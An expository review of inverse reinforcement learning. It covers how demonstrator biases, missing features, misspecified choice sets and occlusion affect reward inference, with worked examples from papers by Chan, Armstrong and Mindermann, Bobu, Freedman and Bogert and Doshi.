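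When the learner knew the bias and its strength, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The advantage grew with longer recordings. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with α = 10. Under the illusion of control, the person raises each probability to the power n and then rescales. With n = 0.1, odds of 80 to 20 become about 53 to 47, so despite the bias's name, this person believes they have almost no control.

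The statistical test gave F(8, 806372) = 6102.93 with p < 0.001, but with so many observations even a tiny difference would be significant. The test also compared rational behaviour with the best setting of each bias, chosen from the same results. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The experiment shows that a bias can help inference, but it does not show that people's actual biases do.

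A rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. In the grid, a rational person detours round a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the nearer reward is 1 or 0. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0, so an observer can infer the nearer reward from their route but not from the rational person's.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. A second method estimated the reward weights directly.

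| Steps planned ahead | Log loss over four weights | Similarity of estimated to true weights | Return from using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its weights, because it merged in much the same way under all four options. The log loss for that driver was close to 1.386, the value for guessing among four weights. The other drivers left the road to overtake the front car when they cared enough about speed, which roughly halved the number of plausible weights. However, the learner knew the planning horizon exactly, and the second method started its search from the true weights.

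Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as we like. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, 2, 3 or more and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices don't show how large the reward is. A Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. With enough recordings, the learner can infer the reward from the error rate, but only if it knows α.

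One suggestion is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. Some drivers left the road, which is a reason to try this only in a simulator.

### When a bias passes for noise

In the other set of experiments, the learner assumed Boltzmann noise with α = 10 whatever the person's real bias was. This harmed inference far more than the choice of bias had when the learner knew the bias. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the recordings and keep its prior. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in plots, but the same pattern appears in the simplified grid above, where keeping the prior gives a log loss of 3.2 and interpreting one walk with the wrong model raises it to 5.6.

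An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Learners that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did learners that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon. Hong and colleagues' bound suggests some tolerance of small errors, but the errors in these bias models were not always small.

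Newer models of planning allow the bias to vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) describes a demonstrator who mixes policies with different horizons, in proportions that depend on the current state. Each policy plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a separately learned estimate of the value of everything after that. This fits psychological experiments in which a mixture of planning depths explained people's choices better than any single depth. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the idea that people save attention by planning with a simplified picture of the situation, and that learned habits affect what they leave out. Both approaches require estimating more than a fixed-horizon model does, so a learner has more ways to explain the same behaviour.

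### The unused gym membership

Knowing the demonstrator's bias does not always make the reward recoverable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. Psychologists have long found that this describes people better than the usual exponential discounting, which multiplies the reward by γᵗ.

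In their example, k is 1. Buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16 and the later benefits have a utility of 30. At home, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to doing nothing. Once they have paid and are at the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home, having paid for nothing. A learner that assumes exponential discounting can't explain this as a plan, because exponential discounting guarantees that preferences stay the same as time passes. It must treat the purchase as a random mistake or infer that people enjoy buying memberships.

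This person is *naive*, since they don't foresee that they will change their mind. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never buys the membership. Someone who gets no benefit from exercise also never buys it, so a learner that sees only the refusal can't tell the two apart, even if it has a correct model of a sophisticated planner.

Skalse and Abate extend the Boltzmann model to demonstrators who do not discount exponentially, and prove that their behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. A short planning horizon also counts as non-exponential discounting. Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with this because their learner chose from a short list of reward functions, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition.

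### Learning the bias from many tasks

A designer who doesn't know a demonstrator's bias might guess it, but this is risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

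Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They treat the demonstrator as a *planner*, a function that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. They model the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so they can use one network for all of them.

Their first algorithm requires some tasks with known rewards. It trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies on those tasks, then freezes the network's weights. On each new task, it adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did. The second algorithm works without known rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents and infers a provisional reward for each task, then adjusts the network and the rewards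 together.

The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewards each. The first algorithm received the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The scores are the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it uses the inferred reward.

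| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive hyperbolic with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
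| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the performance lost by using a network, because an exact planner scored 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator. Their conclusion is fair for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even when it ignored a bias, but with noisy demonstrators it often failed completely. They report no exact planner that allows for noise, which would have been a stronger baseline.

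Ignoring the bias did little harm in the top rows. This seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' results, but they used log loss, which penalises errors about all the rewards. In these gridworlds, the learner does well if it finds the cell with the best reward, and a biased demonstrator without noise usually ends up there.

The second algorithm depended heavily on its assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal. Without the initial training on optimal agents, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. Without the training, the network and the inferred rewards together fitted the behaviour, although the rewards were useless on their own.

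### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

That failure is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that already knows the demonstrator's complete policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits the policy, because some planner always turns that reward function into the observed policy. Four of the possible pairs of planner and reward function cause particular trouble.

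| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a driver who brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | The driver wants nothing and brakes by rule |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | The driver wants only to do whatever they are doing |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | The driver hates everything they do |
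| The true planner, but it reverses the sign of the reward first | The true reward with its sign reversed | The driver loves near misses and is very bad at having them |

Observing the driver on other roads doesn't help distinguish the four explanations, although it can resolve the ordinary ambiguity of rewards. All four perfectly predict the driver's complete policy, which covers every situation.

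Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner from the simplest pair on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three explanations, so each is almost as short as the simplest pair. The fourth adds only two sign changes to the true explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

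They also argue that the true explanation is considerably longer than the first three. It has to specify how strong each bias is and which actions are mistakes, and people from different cultures disagree about that. This part is a conjecture, and it is weaker. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour. If something in the brain resembles a planner working on a reward, a program that describes both might be shorter than one that lists the behaviour directly. The same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, where we could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

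The explanation with reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. It has two extra sign changes, and how much a preference for simplicity counts against them depends on the programming language. The driver's behaviour can't show whether the explanation is correct. A robot that accepted it would try to give the driver as many near misses as possible.

### Assumptions from outside the data

Assuming that people get what they want more often than its opposite would be enough to rule out the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what a person wants or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation alone. Shah and colleagues' initial training on optimal agents served the same purpose. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share many such assumptions.

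Information about how a person reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. The two reward functions are opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the chance of winning is above or below one half. We would still have to be sure that the program's variable names mean what they seem to mean.

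*Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that could search an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that chooses actions by those numbers. It could then return a reward function far more complicated than the program itself. This method would work only for agents built that way, and it would find nothing in a human brain. A version for people would need assumptions about how human minds work.

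Language models may already contain some of those assumptions, since they learn from text in which people explain each other's behaviour. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* reports that the older model GPT-3 interpreted a few simple stories about people's goals reasonably well. Using a language model this way would give the learner ordinary human judgement about motives, including its common mistakes.

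Some economists doubt that there is a hidden reward to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the practice of treating irrational choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. The practice assumes that people have an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by their psychology. If there is no such agent, the reward a learner infers by subtracting the biases is partly a judgment about what the person ought to want.

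### Bounding the error instead of modelling it

The learner can also avoid modelling the bias by assuming only a limit on how much it costs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a number εₖ, and keep every reward function r that satisfies

best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k

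Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all would satisfy any limit. Each new demonstrator can only remove candidate rewards, so the method works only if the true reward satisfies every limit.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small limits. The optimal policy then does well under every remaining reward. The second applies when some demonstrator's limit excludes each seriously wrong reward, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. That limit can't be much higher than the demonstrator's actual loss.

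A constant reward also passes every test. To avoid choosing it, the learner takes the rewards that pass and picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score was the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

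| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

The maximum entropy method fitted a reward to the average behaviour, in which nearly everyone ignored nearly every portal. The feasible-set method could combine what each person did well. Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using up to five demonstrators who each knew one of five calculation tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% from giving every answer the same score.

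The limits are an assumption about rationality, because they usually exclude the reversed reward, under which the demonstrators would be performing very badly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

Combining demonstrators works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose everyone in the simplified grid is too short-sighted to notice the far reward of 4, so they all walk to the near reward of 1. Each of them loses 3 before any rescaling. A limit of 1 on this loss would exclude the true rewards. A limit of 3 would keep them, but it would also keep the opposite case, in which the near reward is worth 4 and the far one 1. Adding more short-sighted demonstrators who start from the same cell would not exclude either possibility.

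## Robots whose list of possible goals leaves out the real one

Kim and colleagues' learner can find the true reward only if that reward is among its initial candidates. A set of candidates that are all linear in the features can easily leave it out, because people may care about something that none of the features measures.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The designer of a household robot can't list everything that might matter in a stranger's kitchen, so someone will eventually push the arm for a reason that the robot's features can't express. Most methods then choose the candidate reward that best explains the push, without checking whether it explains the push well.

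### A push away from a laptop

Suppose the arm carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its only feature, Φ, is the cup's height above the table, added up over the steps of the path. Bobu and colleagues use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the arm picks the path with the lowest θΦ. A positive weight θ keeps the cup low. After a push, the usual update is

θ_new = θ − η(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

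Φ_planned is the total height of the path the arm was following, Φ_pushed is the total height of that path after the push has bent it, and η sets the size of the update.

A person sees the cup heading for their laptop and shoves the arm sideways, lifting it a little. If the weight θ and the learning rate η are both 0.5 and the push adds 0.6 metres to the total height, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A second push with the same effect brings it to −0.1, so the robot acts as if people wanted their cups carried high.

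The robot uses this weight everywhere, so even on a table with no laptop it lifts the cup as high as it can, and any spill falls further. If a laptop lies on the direct route, the arm goes straight over it, because only height affects the cost function. The person then has to push again, and if that push also lifts the arm, the weight becomes even more wrong. A perfectly level push would not change the weight, so the arm would head for the laptop again next time.

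### Testing whether any reward explains the input

The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose is to estimate how well the available rewards explain what the person did, and to learn little when none of them does. For a full demonstration, they use a Boltzmann model over paths:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(path))

The number β plays the same part as α in the earlier Boltzmann models. Most methods fix it in advance. Here the robot estimates it together with the weights, starting from a prior b(θ, β) and updating it after each demonstration:

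b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(path | θ, β) b(θ, β)

If some weighting θ of the features makes the path look nearly optimal, the robot concentrates probability on that weighting and a high β. If no weighting does, it shifts probability to low values of β. At β = 0, every path is equally likely under every weighting, so the demonstration provides no information about θ and the robot keeps its prior. The weight vector must have a fixed length, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would leave the path probabilities unchanged.

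This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues instead compare the actual push u with u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose the person pushes with a force of 8 units sideways and 6 upwards. If height were all they cared about, 6 units upwards would have been enough, so the difference in the formula is 100 − 36 = 64. For someone who pushes 6 units upwards and 1 sideways, the difference is 37 − 36 = 1, so β is 64 times as high.

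The robot then turns β into a probability p that its features can explain the push. To do this, it uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and also considers how well the change in features fits the weights. The update becomes

θ_new = θ − ηp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

With p = 0.1, the first push away from the laptop lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.47 instead of 0.2. The robot still doesn't account for the laptop, but the mistaken change to the weight is much smaller. If p is low, the robot could also stop and ask what the person wants.

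### Twenty-four people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting and a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the robot spread its probability over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

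In the main user study, another 12 people pushed the arm while it worked. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the feature the person was trying to correct. Each participant used both the standard update and the new one. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, so everyone was teaching the same preference.

When the robot lacked the feature, the new update brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in plots. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly. This is plausible because the method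 keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it what the person wants.

### When a wrong feature fits

The test can fail to detect a missing feature if another feature happens to fit the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position and again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths people demonstrated also stayed clear of the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Arora and Doshi say that features must cover the different aspects of a preference and also distinguish between them, but these demonstrations did not let the features distinguish them. Paths that passed close to the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, so varied demonstrations help the test detect a missing feature.

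A robot can also mistakenly judge that its list leaves out the real goal. Here the robot had the right feature, the cup's height. The path with the lowest total height drops to the table immediately and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt to stay low. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the feature.

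A low β also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A missing feature can cause it, but so can a person who plans badly, like the biased demonstrators in the previous section. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible reward function makes detection harder, because some version of it will fit almost any single input. A neural network, for example, could fit the push away from the laptop as a preference for that exact path.

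### Finding the missing feature

Generating many features automatically can make omissions less likely. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) builds candidates from powers and products of the state variables, then keeps those that correlate with how probable the demonstrated trajectories are. For example, matching the averages of a position and its square also matches the position's variance. But these features can't supply the laptop's position if the recordings don't include it.

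Another approach is to teach the robot the missing feature before it learns any weights. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), this produced rewards closer to the true one than those learned by a neural network trained on demonstrations with the maximum entropy method. The network learned roughly where a laptop or a person was, but not how to weigh that against the other features. Its results also depended heavily on which demonstrations it received.

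People can also say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit the robot's features. When told not to spill coffee on a laptop, FLEX adds distance to the laptop as a feature, widens this to all electronic devices, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations as usual. The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in small simulated grids, scoring each method from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

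| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Feature irrelevant | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these faults around FLEX's three kinds of edit, which favours FLEX. It also did well with typed corrections from 12 people, who rated it significantly better at understanding what they meant than the method that only adds features. But because it relies on the language model's common sense, it copes badly with unusual personal preferences. It also ignores how strongly someone feels, so "even further away from the laptop" doesn't raise the weight. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses the demonstrations to interpret ambiguous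 instructions and marks which parts of the state matter. Training then makes the reward ignore the other parts, which removes false explanations but can't add a missing feature.

Sometimes the feature is on the list but the demonstrations neglect it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own level of attention βᵢ:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(path))

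Here θ holds reward weights, so a higher total is better. If people always keep the cup upright but carry it past the laptop at very different distances, either they don't care about the laptop (θᵢ is near zero) or they weren't paying attention to it (βᵢ is near zero). The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if someone were controlling them, tells people which features these are, and asks for new demonstrations.

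In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, the score of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature it had neglected. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered the score by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The differences were significant but small, and the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

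In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot keeps what the earlier demonstrations showed about the features people attended to, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and concentrates its questions on those neglected features. In simulation, this improved the score by an average of 13% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to focus on improved the learned reward further. But in some simulations, the score fell again when the questions stayed on one feature for too long, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. Both of Merker and colleagues' methods need a list that already contains the neglected feature, while FLEX can write a new feature.

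### Features in the wrong units

The slip-road example showed that the units of the features can change the inferred weights. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, criticise Abbeel and Ng's method for needing the correct scales. That method relies on the bound

difference in value ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖difference in feature counts‖

where w holds the true weights. A small difference in counts guarantees a small loss only if the weights are not too large, and their size depends on the units. Suppose a person cares equally about each centimetre of the cup's height and of its distance from the laptop, but the designer measures height in centimetres and distance in metres. A learner that stops when each average is within 0.1 of the demonstrator's can be a millimetre off in height and 10 centimetres off near the laptop. The second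 error costs the person a hundred times as much.

Neu and Szepesvári instead compare the learner's action probabilities with the demonstrator's in each state, and measure each update by how much it changes the policy. Changing the units then doesn't affect the sequence of policies the learner goes through, at least when the updates are very small. If several sets of weights give the same policy, changing the units can still affect which set the learner ends up with.

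### Options the person never had

A robot can have all the right features and still be wrong about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper may have chosen rationally among the packets they noticed.

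If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied errors that the robot can't detect this way. They simulated 24 cases of each kind of error in gridworlds with lava, where the person picked the best route among their real options. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that has the correct list, so negative regret means the error helped.

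| Robot's list compared with the real options | Could the person choose the best route on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did little or no harm. The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from a short list and a long one, the robot gains exactly as much by assuming the long list when the short one is real as it loses by assuming the short list when the long one is real. The average regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. But if a designer tends to leave options out, the harmful mistake is the more likely one.

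The last row is the catastrophic case, with a worst-case regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above. Suppose the person can take only two routes, one through five cells of lava and one through six, and picks the first. The robot wrongly believes the alternatives were one route with two cells of lava and another with none. It considers two possible rewards, +1 or −1 for each cell of lava, and uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1. With the correct list, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes lava. With the wrong list, they are 160 to 1 that the person *likes* it, because the person seems to have picked the route with the most lava. Estimating β would not reveal the error, since a liking for lava explains the choice very well.

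Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options. In the lava example, adding the six-cell route that the person really rejected reduces the odds in favour of liking lava from 160:1 to 45:1, which is still badly wrong. A long list can also cause the error. In the peanuts example, the robot mistakenly included a packet that the shopper never saw. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, which led to a regret of 0.67.

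### Actions, information and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe related errors in everyday data. If we wrongly believe that someone could have taken an action, we may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. It can also be hard to decide what counts as an action, since a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about their values. We may also be wrong about what a person knows. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them. Long-term plans are a different problem because recordings often cover only a small part of them. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that understands the plan but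 gets two days wrong predicts only 98, so choosing the more accurate model would select the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here means what the person does on day 100.

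## Patrolling robots seen only part of the time

Recordings of a short task can also have gaps, because a camera covers only part of a room and people walk in front of it. Kenneth Bogert, Prashant Doshi and their colleagues have studied such occlusion since 2014, mostly with a robot that has to get past two patrolling robots without being seen.

In the first experiments in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014), the robot starts just inside a room and watches a corridor through the open door. It has to reach a goal without coming within about three cells of a patroller that is facing it. The robot needs to predict the patrollers' movements, not imitate them, so it infers a reward function for each one, works out the policy which that reward implies, and runs the policy forward from the last sighting. It then uses the predicted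 positions to plan a route and a time to set off.

### Ten steps, four of them hidden

Suppose a single patroller walks from cell 1 of a corridor to cell 5, turns round, walks back and turns round again. A lap takes ten steps, eight moves and two turns. The watching robot sees only cells 1 to 3, so it misses the four steps that start in cells 4 and 5.

| Count per lap | Whole lap | Visible steps | Difference |
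|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Turns at the near end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turns at the far end | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The learner goes wrong even if it starts with exactly the right weights. It compares predicted counts for the whole lap with observed counts from only the visible part, so the maximum entropy update lowers the weights on moving and on turning at the far end. To match the observed counts, the learned model must describe a patroller that never turns at the far end and spends four of every ten steps standing still or turning elsewhere. A robot that relies on this model will expect the patroller in the wrong place.

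Watching more laps doesn't help, because every lap has the same gap. Dividing by the number of visible steps helps little. It makes the share of moves 83%, close to the true 80%, but near-end turns rise from 10% to 17% of all steps and far-end turns stay at zero.

### Comparing only the visible cells

The first remedy is to restrict the predicted counts to the visible cells as well. The learner still simulates the whole patrol, but it adds up features only where it could have seen them. With the right weights, it now predicts 5, 1 and 0, which matches the observations, so the weights don't change.

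However, the learner always observes and predicts zero visible turns at the far end, whatever weight it gives them, so the usual update never changes that weight. The weight still affects what the learner sees, because a patroller that didn't turn there would not come back into view. Bogert and Doshi therefore use a search method that tries different weights and compares how well they fit, without calculating which way to change each one.

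Several rewards can still fit the observations equally well. For example, the patroller might turn round in cell 4 after waiting there. If it stays out of sight for four steps on average, it produces the same visible counts as a patroller that walks to the end. A robot that infers this behaviour will treat cell 5 as always safe.

In the 2014 simulations, the learner knew the map, the possible features and the 33% chance that a patroller's action would fail. The features recorded whether a patroller moved and where it turned around. Bogert and Doshi varied the share of cells the robot could see and ran each setting 200 times in a small corridor and 400 times on a larger office floor. The robot reached its goal unseen in at most about 60% of runs. After watching for about 350 seconds, it did as well as a robot that knew the patrollers' policies in advance, so most of the remaining failures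 came from the difficulty of the task. In tests with three real robots and about 10% of the cells visible, the success rate also rose to about 60% with longer watching and did not differ significantly from the rate in the simulations.

The two patrollers sometimes met in the corridor, and one had to stop or step aside. A learner that ignored these meetings became less accurate as it saw more of the corridor. With everything visible it did no better than with 10% visible, probably because it treated the meetings as noise in each robot's own patrol. Bogert and Doshi solved this by modelling each meeting as a game whose possible outcomes are the pairs of actions in which neither robot would gain by changing only its own action. If the learner can't see a meeting, it keeps all these outcomes and gives more weight to those that best predict the visible part of the patrol.

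### Filling in the missing steps

The second remedy estimates what happened in the gap. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, replace the observed count of each feature with an expected count:

expected count of feature k = average over recordings Y of Σ Pr(Z | Y, θ) φₖ(Y, Z)

Y is the visible part of a recording, Z is one way of filling in the rest, and φₖ(Y, Z) is the total of feature k over the completed recording. The sum runs over every possible Z. The probabilities depend on the weights θ, which the learner doesn't know yet, so it alternates between two steps:

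1. Start with random weights.
2. In the expectation step, or E-step, use the current weights to calculate the probability of each way of filling the gaps, and from these the expected counts.
3. In the maximisation step, or M-step, treat these counts as if they were observed and fit new weights with the ordinary maximum entropy method.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

Suppose the patroller in the example can move forward, turn round or stand still. There are five ways it can leave cell 3 and reappear there after exactly four hidden steps: it can walk to cell 5 and back, turn round three times in cell 4, or turn once in cell 4 and stand still for two steps, in any of three orders. With all weights at zero, the E-step assigns each of these a probability of 20%, so the expected counts are 6.4 moves and 0.2 far-end turns per lap. If the weight on a move is 1 and the others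 are zero, the probability of the walk to cell 5 is 65%, and the expected counts rise to 7.3 moves and 0.65 far-end turns, closer to the true counts of 8 and 1.

Bogert and colleagues reject the simpler method of filling each gap with the single most likely action, because two actions are often almost equally likely and choosing one would discard the uncertainty. Other researchers have used expectation-maximisation to infer which of several hidden reward functions a demonstrator was following at each moment.

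Bogert and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors, some of them hidden by forest. The learner received up to 50 recordings of five steps each. When the same sectors were hidden every time, the method that left hidden steps out of the observed counts but not the predicted ones never reached zero inverse learning error. Comparing only the visible sectors did reach zero, and so did filling in the hidden steps with expectation-maximisation, which therefore had no clear advantage. But comparing only the visible sectors requires the same sectors to be hidden in every recording. When the forest changed between recordings, only expectation-maximisation could be used, and it still worked well.

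### A grip the camera could not record

In another test from the same paper, a human demonstrator sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour while a motion-capture system and a video camera recorded the person's arm. Twelve of the balls were soft clay, which the person gripped gently, but neither system recorded the force. The learner's model included a gentle grip that usually took longer, so the timing was evidence of which grip the person used. A robot arm then sorted the balls using the inferred reward. The weights in the table are for handling each type of soft ball gently, and only their relative sizes within a row matter.

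| Method | Balls damaged | Balls dropped | Weight, red | Weight, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hidden grip | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compares visible features | 5 | 3 | 1.06 | −0.78 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Knows the grip | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

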